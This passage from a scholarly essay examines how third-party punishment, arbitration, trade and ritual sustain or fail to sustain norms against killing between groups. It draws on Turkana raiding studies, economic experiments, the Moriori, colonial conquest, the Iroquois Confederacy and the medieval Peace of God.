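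This resembles Fearon and Laitin's in-group policing, but it addresses two weaknesses of their version. The victim's community knows whose job it is to look for the culprit, so it doesn't have to guess whether anyone is looking. The pact-holder also has a personal reason to act against one of his own people, because he stands to lose his reputation if he does nothing.

The pact is less useful when nobody knows which community the killers came from. It also binds only the two sides that made it. Five clans would need ten pacts to cover every pair. If clan A broke its pact with clan B, the pacts would not oblige C, D or E to respond, and B would have to rely on retaliation.

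### Whether arbitrators need force

The arbitrators in Boyd and Mathew's model never punish anyone. People obey a ruling because they want to keep cooperating with their partner, and the same motive could sometimes be enough for clans. Suppose a court finds that A raided B and orders it to pay 5, which would make good B's loss. If A refuses, the two clans go back to raiding each other, and A loses 2 in every later year. It will pay if

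2δ/(1 − δ) > 5,

which requires δ, the weight it gives to next year, to be above about 0.71. Fear of endless raiding was enough to prevent the first attack when δ was above 0.6. A clan with a δ of 0.65 would therefore not choose to start a war, but if a few of its young men started one, it would refuse to pay the full compensation.

The court could make payment easier to accept by setting a lower award. An award of 4 requires a δ of only about 0.67, but it leaves B with a loss of 1. If the award is 3 or less, A loses nothing by raiding and then paying.

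Obedience depends much less on patience when force backs the court's rulings. If C, D and E will each take 2 from a clan that defies the court, A loses 6 at once by refusing, so it will pay 5 even if it cares nothing about the future. The court doesn't need its own fighters. It tells the three clans whom to punish and when, which reduces the risk of punishing the innocent and lets them act together. But each of them would still prefer to leave the punishing to the others.

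The state backed the Enga courts, at least formally, and a Kalinga pact-holder could use violence against offenders, so neither group relied entirely on persuasion. These cases fit the view that arbitration can end many feuds when both sides want to stop fighting, but that it needs some threat behind it when one side would rather continue.

A strong clan is the hardest to bring before a court. If it can halve each penalty, it loses only 3 by defying the ruling, less than the 5 it owes, so it will pay only if it also values peace with B. The court may be tempted to favour it to avoid a confrontation. Boyd and Mathew find that arbitration can survive such bias. When arbitrators tend to excuse the mistakes of well-connected people, less connected people do worse, but under a wide range of conditions they still do better by cooperating with the favoured people than by having nothing to do with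 them. A weak clan might likewise accept a court that regularly undercounts its dead, because it has no better protection.

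## Which groups the norm protects

A norm against killing protects only the groups whose members' deaths count as offences. Many peoples punish killing inside some boundary, such as the tribe, and permit or reward it outside. In the five-clan example, all five clans have so far been inside the boundary. Suppose instead that only some of them are, and that members punish raids on fellow members but ignore raids on outsiders. Clan A is a member and, as before, gains 3 from a raid and loses 2 to each punisher.

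| Clans inside the boundary | Members left to punish a raid on a member | A's net result from raiding a member | A's net result from raiding an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | −3 | No outsiders left |

A norm that covers only three of the five clans protects none of them, because if one raids another, only the third is left to punish it, and a single punisher can't make a raid unprofitable. Extending the norm to a fourth clan protects all four but leaves the fifth as the only one still worth raiding. That clan may be worse off than if there were no norm, since raiders who once had four possible victims now have one.

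### Turkana raids

The Turkana keep the peace over a very wide area and fight lethal wars beyond it. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied a representative sample of 88 recent raids. Mathew collected the data during nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, according to the study's *Supporting Information*. She recruited nomadic herders who had come to a border town to trade or water their animals, because the risk of raids made it too dangerous to work in the surrounding settlements. The sample therefore comes from an area with frequent fighting and depends on what the men remembered and were willing to tell.

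Turkana warriors carry assault rifles and travel up to 60 miles to steal cattle, attack villages or avenge earlier raids. Most of the men in a raiding party are not relatives or people who deal with one another from day to day. *Turkana warriors' call to arms* (Mathew 2022) puts the average party at 315 men. At a 1% risk of death per raid, a party of that size loses about three men, and a man who goes on ten raids has nearly a 10% chance of dying. Those who return gain 3 to 11 cows on average, depending on the kind of raid.

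Men have several reasons to fight despite the danger. *Intergroup conflict* reports that some reluctant men join because the organisers promise them an attractive share of the spoils. Others may fear the beatings and fines that age-mates impose on cowards and deserters. Mathew and Boyd argue that the rules of warfare benefit all Turkana, who they say number half a million, at the expense of smaller groups such as a man's own clan or neighbourhood.

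The same people condemn a raid on other Turkana as banditry. This distinction has a very large effect on mortality. War with other groups causes about half of all deaths among adult Turkana men, while violence between individuals causes about 1%. Peace among the Turkana probably helps them fight other groups, because three hundred armed strangers can march together only if they don't expect to rob one another. A people who can raise such a party can take grazing land and water from neighbours who can't. Third-party punishment thus sustains both peace among the Turkana and war with other groups.

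Peace within the group has weakened in places. *From Raiders to Rustlers* describes the Ngoroko, marginalised young men who formed permanent bands of armed cattle thieves and became responsible for much of the violence among the Turkana. The article attributes their rise to changes that disrupted the authority of older generations over younger ones, including colonial rule, firearms and the spread of markets.

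The norm also used to protect some members of the opposing group. Willis Okumu's thesis on violence between Turkana and Samburu herders around Baragoi describes earlier research reporting that raiders spared women and children. A woman took her husband's identity, whatever her ethnic group at birth, so people held that women "belonged to everyone". Attackers in Baragoi now target women and children too. No outside power seems to have enforced the old restraint, and its collapse suggests that such a rule can easily fail when neither side punishes its own men for breaking it.

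The Kenyan army briefly stopped Turkana raids on the neighbouring Pokot. Well-armed Turkana attacked Pokot homesteads several times in the late 1960s, killing people and taking large herds. The Pokot complained to the district authorities, but the police acted only weeks later. After a Pokot member of parliament raised the matter, the government stationed an army unit at Kapedo, on the border. *Ethnic conflicts in North-West Kenya* reports that this brought a short peace because warriors on both sides feared reprisals from the army. In 1974 the Turkana resumed raiding and went 30 to 50 kilometres into Pokot territory. The threat of reprisals could evidently deter Turkana warriors from killing outsiders, but their own community did not deter them.

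### Whether the punishers are bystanders

Nicolas Baumard and Pierre Liénard argued that the Turkana sanctions are not third-party punishment. A man who deserts in battle endangers his companions, so when they beat him they are punishing someone who threatened their own safety. They also benefit from punishing him. Raiding is also a way for an ambitious man to gain status and livestock. On this view, the behaviour of individuals explains Turkana warfare, without supposing that it evolved for the good of the group.

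Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Reply to Baumard and Liénard*, answered that such an account has to explain why concern for reputation would produce cooperation on the scale they observed. This is difficult because the raiding parties are large. Suppose a party of 300 expects to lose three men. If one man deserts and the party still loses three, the risk to each of the other 299 rises from 1% to about 1.003%. That increase seems too small to make any of them risk a fight with the deserter and his relatives.

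This calculation may understate the harm, since one man who flees at the wrong moment can start a rout. It also matters less if the whole age-group carries out the beating, because each man then faces little risk. The conduct of men who had stayed at home would be better evidence, since a coward put none of them in danger. Turkana who heard stories about an invented coward condemned characters who failed to punish him. This supports Mathew and Boyd, though condemning a character in a story takes no effort.

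The dispute affects how far the Turkana can serve as a model for bystanders to a raid. If Baumard and Liénard are right, people punish offences that threaten them, and clan C has no such reason to act when A raids B. If Mathew and Boyd are right, many people can learn to punish an offence that barely affects them. But the offence the Turkana punish is still a failure to fight outsiders.

### Experiments with money

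*Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) tested whether bystanders care which group a victim belongs to, using players from two small groups in Papua New Guinea. One player received 10 kina, the local currency, and could share it with a second player who had nothing. A third player had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them to punish the first player, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. In some games all three players came from the same group, and in others the first, second or third player was the outsider.

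Third parties punished selfish dividers much more when the recipient came from their own group, whichever group the divider belonged to. For the clans, this means that C's response to a raid depends mainly on whether the victims are C's own people. Third parties also punished members of their own group who treated another member badly, so the result doesn't mean that C will excuse its own people whatever they do.

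The dividers, however, expected leniency from a punisher of their own group, and they shared less when they had one. A raider who wrongly expects leniency from his kinsmen will likewise attack even though they would punish him. The experiment is limited as evidence about killing, because the loser only went without a few kina, nobody could retaliate, and the punisher faced no danger.

An experiment by Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, shows the other side of parochial enforcement. Two groups compete for a prize, and each member decides how much of his own money to spend on winning it. If the groups spend X and Y in total, the group that spends X wins with probability

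X/(X + Y).

Every member of the winning group receives V, including those who spent nothing. Each extra unit a member spends raises his expected winnings by about VY/(X + Y)², so a selfish member stops spending when this falls to 1. With two equal groups, that happens when X = V/4. If V is 1,000 points, each group should spend 250 in total, however many members it has.

Groups of four spent far more than predicted, and towards the end of the experiment their losses were 257% of the predicted level. When members could see one another's contributions and punish those they disapproved of, losses reached 869% of the prediction, and members' contributions became much more alike. At that level a group spends about 2.17V in total, but its 50% chance of winning a total of 4V for its members is worth only 2V, so it would do better not to compete.

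Punishment usually looks beneficial in experiments with a single group, because it makes people contribute to something that benefits everyone. Here it made people contribute to a fight that could only redistribute a fixed prize. Each group would have had the same chance of winning if both had spent a tenth as much. The ability to punish free riders within a group may therefore increase killing between groups, unless someone can also punish the group as a whole.

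### Third-party punishment in sixty societies

Experiments and studies of a single people can't establish how common such enforcement is. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026) looked for it in ethnographies of 60 largely non-industrial societies. At least two readers independently read each of 3,961 passages and recorded who punished whom, and on whose behalf. A society counted as having a type of punishment if at least two passages about it contained evidence of that type, confirmed in each case by two readers.

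By this standard, 94% of the societies had third-party punishment and 67% had punishment by victims. Third parties punished on behalf of the community or its norms in 93% of societies, on behalf of relatives in 39%, and on behalf of friends or allies in about 9%. Some of the punishment for the community took place without formal institutions. In a preliminary follow-up of 1,176 texts about this kind of punishment, 38% described enforcement by institutions and 27% described enforcement without them.

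The method probably exaggerates how much more common third-party punishment is than retaliation by victims. Garfield and colleagues found their passages partly by searching for subjects such as "police" and "execution of justice", where third-party punishment is likely to appear. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that third-party punishment exists almost everywhere than that it is the main kind of punishment.

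The ethnographic evidence that Garfield and colleagues coded does not show that people punish attacks on other societies. The coding separates punishment by the punisher's tie to the victim, who may be a relative, a partner or a fellow member of the community, but it has no category for a victim from another society. The cases they describe also involve punishment within a society. The Copper Inuit of the Arctic chose an avenger to kill a murderer, and Tlingit clans in southern Alaska put their own members to death for incest. The same ethnographies might describe a raid on foreigners as an achievement.

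The study suggests that who the norm protects varies with how people live. Societies with more specialised work and political integration had less retaliation by victims, and probably more punishment on behalf of the whole community. Punishment on behalf of relatives was somewhat more frequent where kinship organised more of life. The last two associations are uncertain because their 90% intervals include zero. If they are real, a person's safety depends on family in some places and on membership of a larger political unit in others, and foreigners lack both forms of protection.

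### How competition between cultures could set the boundary

Group-structured cultural selection is one explanation for why the norm's protection so often ends at the edge of an ethnic group. Handley and Mathew (2020) explain it with two rules about livestock in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*.

1. In one population, people learn from one another not to steal from anyone who follows the same rule. In a neighbouring population, they learn not to steal from relatives only.
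2. Members of the population with the wider rule lose fewer animals to one another. It grows faster, and outsiders join it or copy its customs.
3. A single person in the other population can't simply adopt the wider rule. He would break the local norm and become worse off, so he has to move away or wait for most of his people to change together.
4. Over many generations, rules that protect the whole cultural group replace rules that protect only relatives.

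The process creates no comparable pressure to protect a rival population, because a group gains nothing over its rivals by sparing their herds. A norm should therefore protect roughly the people who share it. In this account, people learn the rules, and migrants can adopt those of the group they join, whereas people in Choi and Bowles's simulation inherited their hostility to outsiders.

Competition can only select between groups that differ. Researchers measure the difference with F_ST, the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than within them. Suppose that two groups of equal size either accept or reject a rule, that shares p₁ and p₂ accept it, and that the average share is p. Then

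F_ST = [(p₁ − p₂)/2]² / [p(1 − p)].

If 90% of one group and 50% of the other accept the rule, F_ST is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. If the shares are 75% and 65%, F_ST is only about 0.01, and the groups are too alike for competition between them to have much effect on the rule.

Handley and Mathew measured these differences among 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They asked about 49 norms. F_ST was between 0.002 and 0.058 for clans of the same people and for territorial sections of the Turkana, and between 0.087 and 0.215 for different peoples. Participants also heard 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, whose group varied, and said what the person should do.

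People endorsed cooperation less often the more the stranger's culture differed from their own. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability that they would endorse it. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect. Endorsement did not differ significantly between stories about helping the stranger and stories about not harming him, so the duty not to harm was about as parochial as the duty to help. Sympathy did extend to culturally distant strangers in some stories. People were most willing to share relief food with a hungry woman and to help an injured man on his way to hospital, and cultural distance reduced their willingness least in these cases.

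Group-structured cultural selection predicts this pattern, but the evidence is limited. The 759 participants came from only four peoples, which make six pairs, so a few unusual relationships could produce much of the pattern. Peace could also lead to cultural similarity, since peoples at peace can trade, intermarry and come to share customs. Geographic distance could also explain the pattern. It had no significant effect of its own in the analysis, but its correlation with cultural difference was 0.93, so their effects are very hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms were the best predictor of cooperation and were less strongly correlated with distance, at 0.63.

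The Rendille are an exception that matters for weak groups. They were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another clan of their own people, with which they had more in common. The Rendille are fewer and militarily weaker than the Samburu, and depend on their friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have shaped this norm by deliberation. If so, a people can deliberately extend the boundary when it has a strong enough interest in doing so. The Borana in the sample, who are strongly influenced by Islam, were the most cooperative with other peoples. Islam may draw a wider boundary than ethnicity does.

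### Rival explanations of the boundary

Some evolutionary psychologists think that human cooperation developed in small communities where everyone knew each other, and that people now treat strangers as if they were acquaintances. If so, cooperation should depend more on familiarity, and therefore on distance, than on culture. The Kenyan results count against this, but only as far as the analysis can separate the effects of distance and culture.

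Another explanation is that people prefer partners who follow the same rules because coordinating with them is easier. Handley and Mathew object that people who only need to coordinate have no temptation to cheat, since each does best by doing what the other does. But a man who finds a stranger's cow is tempted to keep it, even if he and the stranger have identical customs.

Moral judgement may also serve the person who makes it. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, defend this kind of account against the view that people judge a breach of a moral rule the same way wherever it occurs. In earlier work across seven societies, they had found that people tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. Condemning a neighbour can protect the person who does it or improve their reputation,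 but there is little to gain from condemning a distant stranger. This explains why clans would overlook a raid on people they never meet, though it explains less well why Turkana would call it wrong to raid distant Turkana but not neighbouring foreigners.

Whichever account is right, people don't seem to need to believe that outsiders are a different kind of human being in order to kill them. Zefferman and Mathew (2026), in *Intergroup Violence Without Essentialist Beliefs*, asked Turkana warriors about children switched at birth with the Toposa, a people of South Sudan with whom they exchange lethal raids, to test whether the warriors thought a child inherits the nature of its birth parents or becomes like those who raise it. Only four of 162 warriors gave answers that suggested a belief in an inborn ethnic nature. Two peoples can therefore carry out lethal raids on each other even though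 members of either could, in principle, join the other.

Smith considers cultural group selection most plausible for large ventures such as warfare, and unnecessary for explaining many smaller forms of cooperation. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Competition between cultures can explain why people spare strangers from their own culture, and a weak group's efforts to seek good relations with a strong one can be explained by self-interest. The cultural account gives little reason to expect a norm that protects everyone, because competition between cultures widens protection within each culture but gives no reason to extend it to rivals.

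### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had a strict ban on killing, which their tradition credits to an ancestor called Nunuku-whenua. Men could settle a quarrel by fighting with sticks, but they had to stop when one of them drew blood. The islanders had no neighbours within reach, so the rule only needed to bind the Moriori themselves.

In 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived from New Zealand with guns. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,600, met to decide what to do. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders held that Nunuku's law was a sacred obligation they could not abandon. The Moriori decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers attacked before the Moriori could make the offer. They killed more than 200 people and enslaved the rest. Disease,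 hardship and despair killed many more, and by 1862 only about a hundred Moriori were left.

The invaders had never accepted the ban and did not think they were breaking a rule. One of them later told a court that they had taken the islands in accordance with their own customs. In the terms of the five-clan example, the attacker gained 3 and lost nothing, because the Moriori's own norm ruled out retaliation and no third group was close enough to act. If the Moriori had fought, their numbers might have given them some chance. The case shows that a norm is weak when it restrains its followers but has no means of restraining anyone else. It is poor evidence that norms against killing are useless.

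Britain became a possible third-party enforcer when it annexed the islands in 1842, but the enslavement of the Moriori continued for about another twenty years. The Native Land Court of New Zealand had the power to penalize Ngāti Mutunga for the conquest, but in 1870 it awarded them more than nine-tenths of the land on the ground that they had conquered it before British rule began.

### Colonial conquest

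European states drew a similar boundary on a much larger scale. By the late nineteenth century they had many rules for dealing with one another, covering treaties, borders, neutral countries and prisoners, but they generally denied the full protection of these rules to the peoples they colonised. In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples. He held that only civilised states were entitled to full political recognition, and that "savages" were entitled only to recognition as human beings.

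The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 applied this distinction to Africa. Fourteen states attended, and no African ruler took part. Under the agreement, a state that took new territory on the African coast had to establish real authority there and notify the other signatories, so that they could object if they had a claim. The signatories also committed to look after the welfare of the inhabitants, but the agreement gave the inhabitants no way to complain. Its rules reduced the risk that Europeans would fight one another over Africa and made their conquest of Africans more orderly.

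A norm could explicitly limit which groups it protected. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned bullets that expand inside the body, but only in wars between states that had accepted the ban. Britain had opposed it, and the British delegate John Ardagh argued that ordinary bullets would not stop a charging "savage". Under his argument, protection from the same injury would depend on who the victim was.

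British campaigns against the Nandi of western Kenya, around the start of the twentieth century, show how conquest worked against a group the norm did not protect. A despatch in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, describes operations that became "a series of raids" lasting two or three days each. Columns of about 40 riflemen and 100 Masai auxiliaries surprised the Nandi at night several times and inflicted heavy damage. In a later despatch, an officer estimated that his force had captured about three-quarters of the Nandi's livestock. He planned to keep up the pressure with patrols until the Nandi were ready to move into a reserve.

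These operations used methods similar to those of the cattle raids by the region's own herders, who became targets in turn. The Turkana once had a large army built for raiding and expansion, and according to *Firearms and Political Power* (Mburu, 2001), their pastoral neighbours greatly respected them. The Turkana declined militarily after they encountered the British colonial army.

The officer who reported the capture of the Nandi cattle called his operations punishment. One of his columns entered the country of the Nyangori, a people related to the Nandi, and punished them for sheltering Nandi cattle. He added that they had long been defiant and had refused to pay the hut tax. Since the colonial government decided who was in good standing, it could treat resistance to conquest as an offence and penalise third parties for failing to support the government.

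## Peace systems and peace leagues before modern states

Norms against killing have usually applied only within a tribe or a people, but some neighbouring societies extended them to one another and kept the peace for generations. It is hard to tell how much third-party punishment contributed, because there were few attacks to punish where the peace held. The most useful evidence concerns who could have acted against an attacker and what happened when somebody broke the peace.

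### What sets peace systems apart

Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021), in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, searched the literature for peace systems, whose members do not make war on one another but may still fight outsiders. They found 16 well-documented cases, including the foragers of the Labrador Peninsula, the tribes of the Upper Xingu in Brazil, the Iroquois Confederacy, the Swiss cantons and the United States since 1865. For comparison, they drew 33 societies at random from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and kept the 30 with usable sources in English.

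They then scored every case from 1 (none) to 4 (strong or many) on eight features that they expected to support peace.

| Feature | Mean in peace systems | Mean in other societies | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-warring values and norms | 3.67 | 2.84 | < 0.001 |
| Common identity above the local one | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.003 |
| Peace leadership | 3.05 | 2.61 | 0.019 |
| Friendly connections between groups | 3.03 | 2.49 | < 0.001 |
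| Dependence on one another | 3.01 | 2.33 | 0.003 |
| Non-warring myths, rituals and symbols | 2.99 | 2.50 | 0.004 |
| Institutions above the groups | 2.91 | 2.47 | 0.064 |
| Nonviolent ways to manage conflict | 2.78 | 2.55 | 0.093 |

Fry and colleagues also ranked the features using a random forest, a machine learning method. It built 2,000 decision trees from random parts of the data, each of which sorted cases into peace systems and others, and then measured how much each feature helped. The scores for all the features add up to 1. Non-warring norms scored highest at 0.213, about twice as high as non-warring rituals, which came second at 0.110.

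None of the eight features is punishment. The two closest to it, institutions and conflict management, did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against enforcement, because a sample of 46 can easily miss a real difference, and Fry and colleagues suggest that institutions above the groups may matter mainly in larger societies.

The high score for norms is less informative than it looks. An ethnographer who lives among people who never fight their neighbours will usually report that they disapprove of fighting them, so the score may partly reflect the peace that the norms are meant to explain. The researchers also compiled a special bibliography for each peace system but used only a standard list of authorities for the other societies, which gave them more chances to find signs of peace in the peaceful cases.

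The researchers filled gaps in the data with average scores, and there were probably many gaps. For peace symbols, the comparison group's 30 scores have a mean of 2.77 and a published standard deviation of 0.35. If coders gave whole numbers, the standard deviation without filled gaps would be at least 0.42.

The sample also mixes tribal cases with Switzerland and the United States, which have governments with courts, police and an army. Peace between Colorado and Kansas is therefore weak evidence on whether groups can keep the peace without a ruler. The tribal cases are better evidence.

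### The Upper Xingu

Ten tribes, whose languages belong to four groups, live around the upper Xingu River. Each governs itself. The anthropologist Thomas Gregor, who first called them a peace system, attributed their peace to trade, intermarriage, shared ceremonies and strong anti-war values they teach each new generation. Some villages specialise, and the Waurá, for example, make the pottery the others cook in. At feasts for dead chiefs, men from different villages wrestle one another before a large audience.

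If one tribe attacked another, there would be eight uninvolved tribes that could act against it. Gregor's explanation, as Fry and colleagues summarise it, does not rely on their doing so. Trade might be enough if an attacker valued it highly. In the five-clan example, suppose that trade with each neighbour is worth 1 a year to A, and that A loses B's trade for good by raiding it. A then gives up a gain of 3 now to keep 1 a year from next year on, which is worthwhile only if

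δ/(1 − δ) > 3,

so δ, the weight A gives to next year, has to be above 0.75. If C, D and E also stop trading with A, it loses 4 a year, and δ has to be above only about 0.43. Trade therefore deters raiders far better when bystanders withdraw it too. But each bystander would also lose the benefit of trading with A, so it has the usual reason to leave this punishment to the others.

Nobody knows how the Xingu peace began, since it already existed when the first ethnographers arrived. It was never complete, as people in the villages feared witchcraft and sometimes killed suspected witches. Raids by tribes outside the system gave its members a common enemy. Since 1961 the members have lived in a reserve protected by the Brazilian state, so the peace since then is not purely their own achievement.

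### The Iroquois Confederacy

The Seneca, Cayuga, Onondaga, Oneida and Mohawk, in what is now New York State, fought chronic wars and feuds with one another before they formed a confederacy. Scholars' estimates of when it formed range from the twelfth century to the sixteenth. According to tradition, a prophet named Deganawidah persuaded them to live like five families in one longhouse. A Council of Chiefs settled common business by discussion and consensus. Condolence rites eased the grief that might otherwise have led to revenge, and a killer's family could offer the victim's relatives wampum (strings or belts of shell beads) in place of another death.

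The council had no police and could not compel a nation to obey. But one version of the confederacy's Great Law, which the archaeologist Arthur Parker published in 1916, clearly provides for third-party punishment by force. If a nation tries to destroy the peace, the other nations' chiefs must warn it, and if it ignores the warnings, war chiefs must drive it out of the territory. Since Parker published this version centuries after the confederacy's founding, it is poor evidence of what the early chiefs would have done.

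The confederacy faced its most severe test in the American Revolution, when its council failed in 1777 to agree on a common policy. Most Oneida sided with the Americans, along with many of the Tuscarora, who had joined the confederacy in the 1720s. Most warriors from the other nations fought for the British. Iroquois fought each other at the Battle of Oriskany that August, and afterwards each side plundered the other's villages. The Great Law's penalty assumes that most nations stay loyal and unite against an offender, but in 1777 the confederacy had hardly any neutral members to carry it out.

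The peace also did not protect outsiders. The Iroquois raided other peoples for captives to replace their own dead, and in the seventeenth century they fought for furs and hunting grounds as well. In March 1649 about a thousand warriors attacked the Wendat, whom the French called Huron, north of Lake Ontario. The Wendat abandoned their homeland, and within a decade the Iroquois had also broken up the Petun, Neutral and Erie nations. Parker's version of the Great Law allows war against a foreign nation that repeatedly refuses to accept the Great Peace. Peace at home presumably made these campaigns easier, as it does for the Turkana, because a Seneca war party could leave its villages without fearing a Mohawk raid.

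An outside threat may be one reason peace systems form. Fry and colleagues think a need for common defence drove the unification of Switzerland, Italy and the United States. Trade seems less likely to be a cause. The warring Iroquois nations exchanged practically nothing before the confederacy, and archaeologists find that trade between them grew after the peace. The European Union is the only clear case in the sample in which leaders deliberately promoted economic dependence to bring about peace.

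### Glowacki's conditions for peace

Glowacki doubts that many of the famously peaceful societies achieved peace in any meaningful sense. Some had nobody to fight. In Polynesia before European contact, the most peaceful societies had fewer than 1,000 people and lived more than 100 kilometres from their nearest neighbour. Others were too weak to fight. The Semai of Malaysia belong to the Orang Asli, one of Fry and colleagues' 16 peace systems, but stronger Malay farmers surround them. Grinning as he aimed an imaginary rifle, one Semai man told the anthropologist Robert Dentan that his people would drive the Malays off their land if they had weapons.

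Glowacki defines peace as generally harmonious relations between groups, with little violence and no threat of violence to enforce them. He argues that peace has several requirements.

1. People must be able to tolerate strangers, as bonobos sometimes can and chimpanzees rarely do.
2. They must gain more from contact than from fighting, usually because each group has goods or knowledge that the other wants.
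3. Both groups need norms against attacking the other, and each must punish its own members who break them.
4. They need a way to end a conflict once it has started, through compensation and a credible sign that the attack will not be repeated.

Leaders and outside mediators make the last two easier, but societies without chiefs often lack both.

In this list, the offender's own side does most of the punishing. When about 150 young Daasanach men in south-west Ethiopia planned a raid, the older age-groups beat them with sticks until they gave it up. An elder of the nearby Erbore described making peace by letting the enemy kill two Erbore, one of whom he called "one of our sons". Such a sacrifice is a convincing signal because no group would make it lightly. The third parties Glowacki describes mostly help the two sides agree on compensation and seldom punish anyone.

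In 2011, a ritual peace on the border between Ethiopia and Kenya broke down without reliable punishment to back it. The Daasanach and the Hamar held peace meetings in August. They buried weapons, slaughtered sheep and poured the blood into holes in the ground, and elders on both sides promised to punish anyone who broke the peace. On 17 September a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man dead at a shared watering hole and escaped into the forest. A week later five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge. Glowacki mentions no punishment of the first killer before the revenge killing, although the elders had promised it and a government official had threatened offenders with prison.

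His article appeared with 30 commentaries. *Police for peace* (2024) argues that he leaves unresolved a dilemma about the incentives for such internal policing. The five-clan example suggests one reason the incentives are weak. If clan A spends 1 to restrain its young men, clan B avoids a loss of 5. A benefits only if B restrains its own young men in return, or if a raid would have brought retaliation. Young men are also a clan's best defenders, so a clan that disciplines them harshly may have fewer left when somebody attacks it.

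Supporters of cultural group selection raise a more basic objection. Glowacki treats a raider's loot and status as temptations that a norm of peace must overcome. But much of that status exists only because people honour warriors and shame cowards, and these are norms too. A society could remove part of the temptation by no longer honouring raiders, without punishing anyone. On this view, a norm of peace spreads where groups that trade and intermarry do better than groups that raid, and it should stop at the edge of a culture, as it does among the Turkana. The Upper Xingu fits less well because peace there crosses four language groups. Those tribes have, however, come to share many customs.

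*Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather than aggressive* (2024), another commentary on Glowacki, concludes that he starts from too high an estimate of how likely groups are to attack each other, because people would rather leave outsiders alone than help or attack them. If most people are indifferent to outsiders, a norm against violence has fewer attackers to restrain, but bystanders will not punish those who do attack.

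Glowacki's definition of peace raises another problem. Pisor, Smith and Deminchuk (2024), in *The evolution of (intergroup) peace hinges on how we define groups and peace*, point out that he accepts a threat of violence from within the group as part of peace, but calls the same threat from outside "pacification". This makes it unclear whether a small society that stops fighting because a state threatens its members is at peace or has only submitted. The distinction is especially awkward for third-party punishment. If five clans left each other alone because each feared the other four, potential victims would care more about the lower death rate than about what it was called, but the clans would not be at peace by Glowacki's definition, even if nobody died in a raid for a century.

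### Trade, marriage and ritual compared with punishment

*The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter 2026) describes mixed evidence on whether trade and marriage prevent war. One comparison of traditional societies found less conflict between communities that traded more food, but other research found that disputes between trading partners were more likely to turn into war. When Turkana communities make peace with their neighbours to share grazing and water, the peace is usually short. In Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, violent conflict is more common where ethnic and religious groups seldom intermarry, though hostility may well prevent the marriages. Some anthropologists think that intermarriage is associated with more war, because people quarrel most with those they deal with most. In Fry and colleagues' sample, intermarriage was somewhat stronger in peace systems,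 but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

These ties have a clear advantage over punishment because a village that wants its neighbour's pots has a reason to keep the peace every day, without anyone having to risk his life to enforce it. But they restrain only people who value them. The young raiders Glowacki describes gain status from a raid, while the whole village loses the trade.

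Shared ritual can help with this by making peace honourable and showing everyone that the others have committed to it. It also makes a breach public, which would help bystanders act together. The Daasanach and Hamar meetings did all this and still failed within a month.

Common interests and ritual most plausibly account for most of the peace in the tribal cases, and punishment probably matters mainly as a restraint on each group's own hotheads. There is little evidence that uninvolved tribes regularly used force against an attacker. But no one has compared peace systems with and without such punishment, so its importance remains a matter of judgement. In medieval and early modern Europe, people deliberately tried to establish such punishment, and their records show some of the results.

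### The Peace of God

In the late tenth century, kings had little power in southern France, and lords with castles and mounted followers fought one another and robbed the peasants on their rivals' land. Bishops responded with a series of councils that historians call the Peace of God. Around 975, Bishop Guy of Le Puy asked the knights of his diocese to swear to leave the property of churches and peasants alone. When the knights objected, he used his nephews' troops to force them to swear.

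The Council of Charroux in 989 cursed anyone who broke into a church, attacked an unarmed cleric or took livestock from peasants. It did not forbid lords to fight each other. A later measure, the Truce of God, limited when they could fight. In 1027 a council at Toulouges, near the Pyrenees, banned fighting from Saturday afternoon to Monday morning, and by the early 1040s some bishops had extended the ban, starting it on Wednesday evening.

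The usual penalty was excommunication, which cut the offender off from the sacraments and from Christian burial. This was a form of outcasting, which enforces rules without force by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation. It also carried a metanorm, because anyone who knowingly kept company with an excommunicated person could incur the same penalty. That rule applied to so many people that in 1078 Pope Gregory VII exempted the offender's wife, children and servants, among others. A lord with a loyal household could thus live under the sentence for years, and those who depended on him had good reason to ignore it.

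In 1038 Archbishop Aimon of Bourges tried to back the peace with force by requiring every man in his diocese aged fifteen or over to swear to oppose anyone who broke it and to take up arms against those who abandoned the oath. They also swore not to withdraw from the pact, even if they lost their property as a result. Priests carrying banners from their churches led the crowd, and for a time the militia frightened lords and pulled down castles.

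The main source for what followed is Andrew, a monk of Fleury. The militia set fire to a castle whose lord it accused of breaking the peace, and Andrew reports that 1,400 men and women who had taken refuge there died. It then marched against Odo of Déols, a powerful lord who refused to join the pact. Some of the peasants rode donkeys and posed as knights to look more formidable. Odo's horsemen routed them near the River Cher, and Andrew writes that more than 700 clerics died. His figures are probably too high, but the militia's defeat is not in doubt.

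Most schemes of this kind fail because people who have not been attacked will not turn out to punish offenders, but thousands did so for Aimon. They were far weaker fighters than the man they set out to punish, however. They also killed people who had merely taken shelter with an offender, the kind of punishment that the Turkana in Mathew's study condemned most. The archbishop was also a great landowner, so a lord could reasonably see the militia as a rival's army.

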